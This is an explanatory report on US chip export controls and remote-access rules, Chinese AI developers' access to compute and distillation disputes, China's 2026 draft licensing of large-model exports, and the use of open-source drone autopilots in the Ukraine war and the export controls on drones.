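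Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. Renting 700 chips in each of several places would therefore not normally keep a Chinese company under the threshold if it used them all to train one model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. The rule restricts the use of finished models less, because each copy can answer its own users without contacting the others.

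The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter files reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat gives operators a strong reason to comply only if they want more Nvidia chips.

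The rule covers exports and transfers of chips, so it does not obviously apply to a Chinese company renting a chip that stays in the United States. Congress may address this with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

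U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so carelessness could be a violation. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the controls would require a finding that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. They could apply to software as well as chips, which might settle the dispute over whether BIS can restrict the use of a closed model through an API. The Senate sent the bill to its banking committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it was still there in June 2026.

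### How Chinese companies got computing power

Some Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia chips before export rules tightened. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first controls. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2023 and 2024. Companies can keep using stockpiled chips after the rules change, but those chips fall further behind the newest ones each year.

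Nvidia also designed chips to fall just under the limits. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits. The H800 had the H100's computing speed but slower links to other chips, at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, so Nvidia could sell it in China until BIS closed this loophole a year later. Nvidia then made the H20, whose TPP was about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's. It was poor for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running finished models. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell more than a million of them in 2024.

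Smugglers supplied chips that BIS would not have licensed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, they had about as much computing power as a million H20s, but the range is so wide that this comparison is rough. Smuggled chips are expensive. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at $2.8 million.

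Renting abroad was cheaper and carried less legal risk. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). Their combined TPP is about 72 million, six times the new threshold, so ByteDance's supplier would now need a licence unless the chips only run recommender systems. The subsidiary provided 73% of the supplier's revenue in 2025, which shows how much some data centres outside China could lose. Downing reports that Nvidia had already set a 51% non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips before the rule came out.

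Chinese companies can also use Chinese chips, though for years the best ones depended on foreign factories. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million chip dies that ended up with Huawei, enough for about a million Ascend 910C processors. TSMC had made the dies for another customer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then tightened checks for chip factories. In June 2025, an American official told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

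Beijing wants domestic production to grow. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that when Washington allowed limited sales of the H200, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese alternatives. Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Chip controls probably strengthened the case for this investment, because a Chinese developer that relied on Nvidia could lose its supply whenever the rules changed.

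Distillation needs no extra chips, and it can spare a developer some of the experiments and computing that went into the original model. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Reasoning is more useful for training than the answers alone because it contains the intermediate steps.

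### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, under a licence that let anyone use and modify them. Like OpenAI's o1, which was previewed in September 2024, R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a set of hard school mathematics problems, against 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and limited how many machines could work on any one token. Faster links would have made some of this unnecessary. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips themselves.

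To turn V3 into R1, DeepSeek relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A common version of this needs a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing. DeepSeek's method instead has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

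If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right answers more likely. Omitting the second model saves memory and computing, which especially helps a company short of chips. But DeepSeek published the method, so American companies with far more chips could use it too.

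OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek replied that V3's training data came from the web and included pages written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately distilled those models. DeepSeek could not have copied o1's reasoning directly, because OpenAI hid the full text from users.

DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that Nvidia had designed to get round the 2022 limits, which shows that those limits were badly drawn. R1 is weaker evidence about tighter limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. In its December 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it.

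### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said it would release the weights on 27 July. Uren reports that K3 ranked third on one general index of AI models, second on another, and first on a test of building websites, but Moonshot itself said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

*White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of using banned chips and distilling Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and a place on the Entity List were possible.

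The accusation about chips is plausible. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to K3's development. Whether Moonshot broke the law depends on how it got access to them. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to acquire such chips anywhere, but BIS had not treated renting computing power as an export. Morrison Foerster calls the November rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

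The claim about Fable is harder to accept as an explanation of K3. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to Fable 5 before it announced K3. That was enough time to collect answers for a late stage of training, but K3's main training must have begun much earlier. Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models for longer.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI has complained about distillation and would gain from blaming it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

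The figures partly support both sides. If each of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic identified contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 46 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the data that DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model a lot in the last stages of training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1, to teach smaller open models to reason much better. Distillation probably saved Moonshot time and money, but a company without its own skilled researchers and thousands of chips could not have built K3 this way.

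### How far behind the open models are

Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models in months, counting from when the best closed model first reached a certain score to when an open model matched it. If a closed model first scored 60 on a test in January and an open one did so in June, the open model was five months behind.

According to Uren, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity by comparing Chinese open-weight models released in mid-April 2026 with closed models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5. The result varied with what the institute measured. It was already going out of date when it appeared in July, because K3 seemed well ahead of the April models.

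Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared Chinese and American models using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. In January 2026, it found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This figure covers general ability and includes closed Chinese models, so it measures a slightly different gap from the British one.

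Both estimates compare released models, but American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased at the time and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it with those tests in mind. About half a year is a reasonable estimate of the gap between models that customers can use, but the gap to the best models inside American laboratories is probably longer.

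### The chips needed to run an open model

Chips still matter after a developer has released a model. Take a model with two trillion parameters, compressed so that each takes up four bits. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights fill:

2 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 10^12 bytes, or about 1 terabyte

An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Running one copy of the model takes at least eight chips, because the model fills 1,000 gigabytes and seven chips hold only 987. Eight hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for the text the model is working on. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, eight would cost $240,000. Few individuals could afford that, but an intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group could, and it might need only a handful of copies.

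Mass use takes far more chips. Suppose that 10 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, and that eight chips running one copy of the model can produce 5,000 tokens a second in total. The service would have to produce an average of 1.16 million tokens a second, which takes about 230 copies, or 1,850 chips. If peak demand is three times the average, the service would need about 5,600 chips. AI agents that work for hours on a task would use many more tokens.

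A shortage of chips can therefore stop a Chinese company from offering its best model to everyone who wants it. Releasing the weights avoids much of this problem. An American or Singaporean company can run the model for its own customers on its own chips, and the November rule does not count that as providing computing to a Chinese company. The developer gains users abroad without needing its own chips to run the model for them, though it may lose the revenue from serving them. This works only as long as the Chinese government, which is considering its own export controls, allows the release.

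### Whether the controls kept China behind

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls may have backfired. They say three years of restrictions created no lasting gap and forced Chinese companies to develop cheap, open models and give them away. The engineering behind DeepSeek-V3 supports part of their argument.

Chinese companies had other reasons to publish their weights. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that a company had to be open for people to use its models, and Uren reports that Z.ai also wanted to contribute to research. Meta had released the weights of strong models without facing a chip shortage. The controls gave Chinese developers a reason to save computing power, but it is much less clear that the controls led them to release their models openly.

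Savings also do not cancel out a shortage if everyone can copy the methods behind them. Suppose that the computing used for the best models, adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold a year, and that a Chinese developer has the same methods but only one *k*th of the chips. It would then be behind by:

delay in months = 12 × log₁₀(*k*)

A developer with a quarter of the computing power would be about seven months behind, and one with a tenth would be a year behind. These figures depend on an assumed growth rate, and distillation could shorten the delay. Still, a developer could be severely short of chips and trail by only a few months, so a narrow gap does not prove that the controls failed.

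Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times. It later hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad.

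These delays support the view that access to American technology still matters to Chinese developers. But the November rule cannot explain why Z.ai missed its November target, since the rule had been in force for only a week. One of Reuters' sources blamed that delay partly on better safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced against distillation of their models. The delays expected from the chip rule are still forecasts from anonymous people familiar with the companies, who may find it convenient to blame Washington for a late product.

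The same report contains evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, it needs about a third of the memory or less, and so fewer chips, to do the same work. Z.ai had still wanted to release the larger model, which suggests that efficiency only partly made up for limited computing power.

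According to Constantin, Moonshot is already adapting by distilling models from Google and Meta instead of OpenAI and Anthropic, looking for computing power in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers. If it is using Meta's open-weight Muse Spark Open, safeguards on an American company's service cannot stop the distillation. European data centres would help Moonshot less, because the November rule applies there too.

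The rule also has costs outside China. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Lower prices help other customers but hurt operators that bought chips expecting to rent them to Chinese companies.

Kimi K4's release date will be a useful test of the forecast. At Moonshot's usual pace, the model would appear around January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres to get licences, so an on-time release would be weak evidence about the rule's effect. A delay until mid-2027 would fit the forecast, but could be partly due to better safeguards against distillation.

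## China's 2026 plan to license exports of its largest models

In October 2026, China's government proposed requiring licenses to export the largest Chinese models. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so their supply may depend more on Chinese policy than on American policy. American chip controls can delay a Chinese model or limit its size, but China's government can order the developer not to publish it.

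### Talks with the companies

Officials had been discussing limits on overseas access with AI companies since about June. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times in July, describes commerce ministry meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two anonymous sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. One said officials had also discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether the government would adopt any.

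Chinese legal experts had already suggested a system for regulating open-source AI at a meeting in May. Developers of basic tools would only have to notify the government, and more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers would be barred from releasing the most sensitive frontier models, or allowed to release them only inside China.

The government was also reacting to the sale of Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, argues that the case was a major cause of the new export rules. It is awkward to block a sale after the staff have left the country,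 and an export rule lets officials step in earlier.

### The draft list and the duty to register

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries (2026) issued *Announcement No. 48*, which contains a proposal and a temporary rule. The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the additions are in AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. The revised catalogue was still a draft in late October, and the announcement set no date for the final version.

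The temporary rule applied at once and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on the commerce ministry's website, even if the export had already begun. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must give details of the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected price.

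Registration differs from a licence because the announcement does not require exporters to wait for approval and gives officials no grounds for turning a registration down. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), in *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, explains that the purpose of registration is to learn in advance what companies want to export. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, so its explanations probably reflect what officials want people to hear.

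### Which models would need a licence

According to Rong's summary of the annex, exporting the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model of any size would also need one if its developer had trained it on "important data", a category in Chinese data law.

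The compute threshold is the same as in the American AI Diffusion Rule, but Chinese developers will probably reach the parameter threshold first. By the formula used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, a model with two trillion parameters that uses 60 billion of them for each token would reach 10^26 FLOP only after training on about 280 trillion tokens, roughly 19 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. A company short of chips could build a model of that size without coming near the compute limit.

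According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 each have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten, so it would meet the third test.

That test makes it harder to escape control by building a smaller model that works just as well. But rankings disagree, and Rong's summary does not specify which one officials would use. A model would also stop meeting the test once ten better ones existed anywhere, open or closed, whereas the fixed thresholds would not adjust as models improved. Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Prohibit or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has promised to remove outdated technology from the catalogue. Until it did, an old model with two trillion parameters would still need a licence.

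The draft also covers AI agents, and some of its thresholds look low. One applies to agents that can split a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. If failures were independent, an agent that just met this threshold would complete all 20 steps only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Rong expects that work agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai could need licences if the companies transferred the technology abroad or installed it there. The draft also lists chip designs, including some for chips made with 14-nanometre or finer processes, though companies could still export the finished chips.

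### What companies could not export at all

The draft would prohibit exports of 14 technologies across the three fields. In AI, these include:

- large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service;
- high-performance agents used only or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work;
- AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code.

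Core data is the most sensitive category in China's 2021 Data Security Law and includes data that concerns national security and the foundations of the economy. A developer could not export a model trained on core data, regardless of the model's size.

The entry on malicious code is harder to apply. It clearly covers a system built to write malware that keeps changing to avoid detection, but many general models can also write harmful code if someone removes their safeguards. AI-assisted searching for software flaws is on the restricted list instead. Good programming models can also find flaws, so a broad reading of this second entry could cover some that meet none of the three tests for large models.

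### How the draft treats open release

*Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's account. Companies could get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source, and the ministry expects them to be able to export almost as soon as they file. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

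Under the ministry's plan, the need for a licence would depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through an API, app or website doesn't receive the technology, so the developer would not need a licence. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would normally require one, but a company could get the licence automatically in lower-risk cases, such as installing the model on its own overseas cloud. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device would be exempt.

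The table compares the draft with the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a large unpublished model's weights abroad | Licence, with exceptions | Licence, automatic in some cases |
| Publishing the weights for the first time | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Sharing weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |
| Foreign use through an API | No new restriction | No licence |
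| Destination | Easier for 18 allied places | Easier for some work with members of the World AI Cooperation Organization |

The main difference is that an American developer can publish its weights without telling BIS, while a Chinese developer would have to go to the government before release. An automatic licence could work much like the email that the American encryption rule of 2000 required, as long as officials do issue it automatically.

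Yuyuan Tantian contrasts American controls, which vary by country, with Chinese ones based on objective technical limits. The contrast is only partly accurate, since the draft favours members of an international AI organisation that China has promoted. China's approach to API access is much looser than the June order against Anthropic. Foreign companies can still try to distil Chinese models through their APIs, although they have little need to when the weights are public.

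### One model before and after release

Suppose the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, and a laboratory in Hangzhou plans to publish a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, trained in China on ordinary web text, on 1 March. In February a Brazilian bank asks for a copy of the weights to run on its own servers. The laboratory needs a licence, which officials can refuse, because the model is above the threshold and not yet public. It could sell the bank API access the same day without a licence.

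The laboratory applies for an automatic licence to publish the weights on 1 March. If the procedure works as the ministry describes, the laboratory gets the licence almost at once. On 2 March the bank downloads the file that it could not freely obtain in February. The weights are now public, so no one needs a licence to pass on further copies. If the laboratory then trains an improved version and keeps it private, that version is a separate technology and would presumably need its own licence.

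Officials who wanted to keep the model in China would therefore have to act before 1 March. They could delay or refuse the licence, or ask the laboratory to remove some abilities. Afterwards they could punish the laboratory or stop its next release, but they could not recall the copies. Under the temporary rule, the laboratory would register the release instead of applying for a licence. An American laboratory would not have to register the release or apply for a licence.

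The result is less clear if the laboratory trained the model on rented chips in Malaysia, as some Chinese companies do. The weights would already be outside China, although the training code and the engineers' knowledge came from China. Officials might treat the transfer of the code as the export. They could also pressure the company, whose managers and staff live in China.

### The registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax

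On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an English version in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text is closer to saying that they completed the release and licensing. The difference matters because the temporary rule requires registration, not permission.

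Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and the post does not name the models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models. The episode suggests that registration did not delay two large companies for long, but it doesn't show how officials would treat an application for a model they considered dangerous.

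### Whether China will stop open releases

Some observers think Beijing is preparing to close its best models. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulation might change soon, because models such as GLM-5.2 were catching up so fast with the world's best. The talks that summer covered open models, and the experts' proposal in May would have kept the most sensitive ones from the public. Once a licensing system exists, the government can make it stricter by ending automatic approval, without needing a new procedure.

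Others think the government wants the option of closing its models but does not plan to use it now. Catherine Thorbecke takes this view in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of models. Two months before the draft, Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable.

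Webster gives several reasons for Beijing to keep allowing releases. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut the high prices of American companies. They also suit developers that are short of chips. He doubts that fear of dissidents would end the releases, because people in China have to pass identity checks and surveillance to reach a large audience online, whatever model they use.

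He considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger. A joint US and British assessment had rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in hacking ability, which may explain why officials tolerated their release. Officials would have more reason to restrict an open model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, since attackers could also use it against Chinese networks. According to the Reuters report, Chinese officials were already worried in July that Washington might use Mythos against them.

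The draft fits the second reading better. The ministries gave open release one of the easiest routes through the licensing system, rather than keeping the most sensitive models from the public as the experts had proposed. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the government had changed the draft in response to companies' concerns. But the lenient wording is weak evidence of what officials would do in a crisis. As Webster notes, the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights by legal or other means, so it does not need this catalogue.

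A refusal or a long delay for a model that meets the tests would be much stronger evidence that Beijing had changed course. Foreign users would keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for better ones.

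## Open-source autopilots and the spread of military drones

On 19 October 2026, China announced new controls on drones, their parts and some of the software that flies them, three days after it proposed licences for exporting its largest AI models. The software is the hardest of these to control because free programs that can fly a drone have been online for more than a decade, and hobbyists, companies and armies all use them. Governments have had more success controlling parts, because someone still has to make and ship the motors, engines and sensors.

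### What an autopilot does

A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, would soon tip over if its motors simply ran at a steady speed. Its autopilot reads gyroscopes and accelerometers, and usually a satellite-navigation receiver, to estimate the drone's angle and position. It compares the estimate with what the pilot or the planned route calls for, corrects the motor speeds, and does all this again hundreds of times a second or more. The usual correction adds three terms:

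correction = P × e + I × (sum of past e) + D × (rate of change of e)

Here *e* is the error, such as the gap between the angle the pilot wants and the drone's actual angle. The P term pushes back in proportion to the error. The I term builds up against a small error that persists, as in a steady wind, and the D term damps the movement so the drone doesn't swing too far the other way. The engineer Nicolas Minorsky published an analysis of this method for steering ships in 1922, so the principle has long been public. Someone has to tune the numbers P, I and D for each aircraft.

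ArduPilot, PX4 and Betaflight are the best-known free autopilots. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* traces ArduPilot to Chris Anderson, a former editor-in-chief of Wired, and two fellow enthusiasts, Jordi Muñoz and Jason Short, who wrote it for a cheap hobby circuit board. According to ArduPilot's developer site, volunteers and paid programmers maintain it, and it can now steer quadcopters, planes, helicopters, ground vehicles and submarines. PX4 grew out of a student project that Lorenz Meier led at ETH Zurich, and many drone companies build on it. Volunteers develop Betaflight for racing drones. It responds very quickly to the pilot but has fewer features for flying without one.

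None of their licences forbids military use. Under ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)*, a company that sells drones running a modified version must offer its customers the source code, but an army that modifies ArduPilot for its own drones does not have to share its changes. PX4's licence lets even a seller keep its changes secret. Because anyone can download all three programs, US export law generally treats them as published and does not restrict them.

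### Operation Spiderweb

Ukrainian volunteers began adapting hobby drones for their army soon after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, first-person-view (FPV) drones, which hobbyists race using video goggles, became one of the war's main weapons. By 2024 Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year.

The best-known attack involving an open-source autopilot took place on 1 June 2025. It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia* describes how Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled more than 100 FPV drones into Russia and used them to attack four airbases. Lorries carried the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, and the SBU had the drivers park near the bases. Pilots elsewhere then controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks.

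Anderson recognised his old project in footage of the attack. "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," he wrote on LinkedIn. Commands sent over a phone network arrive late, so an autopilot helps by keeping the drone level and on course between them. Scroll.media also reports that the warhead armed itself once the drone had reached and identified its target. Identifying the target would have needed image-recognition software in addition to an ordinary autopilot.

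Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that 117 drones had taken out 34% of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. The SBU put the total at 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 aircraft were hit and around ten of them destroyed. Even by the American estimate, the loss is serious, because Russia no longer makes some of these bombers.

ArduPilot saved the SBU some programming, but the SBU could probably have managed without it. Zelensky said that the preparations took a year and a half and that each drone had its own operator. The SBU also needed agents inside Russia, explosives, lorries and knowledge of where the bombers parked, none of which ArduPilot could provide.

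ArduPilot's code of conduct commits its developers to "not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". In a forum thread titled *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user complained of seeing the project's products on military drones in the Middle East. Someone replied that this was regrettable and pointed to the code of conduct, which the team had adopted by a vote. The pledge limits whom the developers help, but they cannot stop armies from using the program. An army they tried to shut out could keep its copy and hire its own programmers.

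A government would also struggle to regulate the team. OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) places key contributors in countries including France, Brazil, Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom. If one country restricted its own citizens' work, contributors elsewhere could continue.

### Target recognition on cheap drones

Jamming is the main defence against drones flown by radio. The signal often fails close to the target, where the jammers are strongest and the drone is flying low, so both sides in Ukraine have added software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a vehicle in the video, and the software follows it even if the signal drops. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that such automation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Her figures came largely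 from people working on Ukraine's drones, and results vary with weather and jamming, so they are better evidence of a large gain than of its exact size.

This technology has also moved from hobby projects to arms contracts. Meier, who started PX4, later founded Auterion, which announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Civilian drones have similar abilities. Guo Xiaobing (2026), an arms-control scholar at a Beijing think tank, writes that accurate automatic tracking, recently a selling point of mid-range and expensive drones, is now standard on ordinary ones.

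It is much easier for a drone to follow an object that a person has chosen than to find the right one unaided. Smoke, camouflage and decoys can mislead a small camera, and a mistake could kill a civilian. Guo reports that in September 2026 a group of government experts meeting under a UN weapons convention agreed for the first time on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, but the agreement does not stop anyone from building one.

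### Which drones the control lists cover

The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement both list drones, but governments wrote the lists mainly for larger aircraft. The table shows the main limits for drones that are not specifically military. BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) sets out the American versions of these limits.

| List | Drones covered | Usual treatment |
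|---|---|---|
| Missile regime, strictest category | Able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Members presume refusal |
| Missile regime, lower category | Range of 300 km with any payload, or a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres | Case by case |
| Wassenaar | Able to fly beyond the operator's sight for an hour or more | Each member decides |
| Wassenaar | Able to do so for 30 to 60 minutes, and to take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h | Each member decides |

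Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone can carry a roughly 50-kilogram warhead well over 1,000 kilometres. Its range puts it in the missile regime's lower category, but its payload is only about a tenth of what the strictest category requires. Iran belongs to neither the missile regime nor the Wassenaar Arrangement anyway. The Mavic 3, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI that both armies in Ukraine have used for scouting, can fly for 46 minutes. DJI rates it for winds of up to 12 metres a second, or 43.2 km/h, just under the Wassenaar limit. A typical FPV drone flies for much less than half an hour and falls outside all four rows.

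Separate munitions lists cover drones of any size designed for military use. But a racing drone does not count as a weapon when a soldier buys it, even if the soldier later straps a grenade to it. Members could close this gap only by licensing a huge trade in toys, cameras and farm equipment. Both groups' lists also exclude software in the public domain, so they do not cover an open-source autopilot, even one that can fly a listed drone.

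The United States has been loosening its own export controls on drones. In January 2026, BIS said its controls "have not kept pace" with the civilian market and let American companies send drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It expected the change to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year. In August, BIS (2026) raised the endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours and lifted those controls on the related software and technology. It kept its restrictions on military users.

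The August rule still controls drones with certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation systems. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) explains that adversaries could otherwise buy a cheap drone and detach the valuable sensor. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the rule eased other controls partly because customers can now get once-sensitive technology worldwide.

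### Western parts in Russian and Iranian drones

Investigators can learn how well controls on parts work by taking apart captured drones. They photograph the markings on each component, identify the manufacturer and, where a serial number survives, ask who bought it. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine. It documented more than 500 components from over 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories, and 82% of the components came from American companies.

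Other studies found the same dependence in Russian weapons. RUSI, a London defence think tank, took apart 27 weapons and military systems in 2022 and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them American. In January 2024 the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts published an analysis of about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons, including drones. Companies based in countries that restrict exports to Russia made 95% of these components.

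These counts show how much Russia and Iran depend on foreign electronics, but not how many parts reached them illegally. Many of the chips are ordinary ones also used in washing machines and cars. Some left the factory before the controls began, and others were first sold lawfully and then passed through several distributors. Trade figures are better evidence of the controls' effect. According to the Kyiv analysis, Russia's imports of the most important military goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the sanctions.

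Russia has had to pay more, though. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised the prices of export-controlled goods sold to Russia by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for other customers. Suppose that a drone cost $50,000 to make, including $10,000 for such goods. An 87% increase would add $8,700, so the budget for 1,000 drones would now pay for about 850. That would be a significant loss for an army that fires drones by the hundred, but it would not end the campaign.

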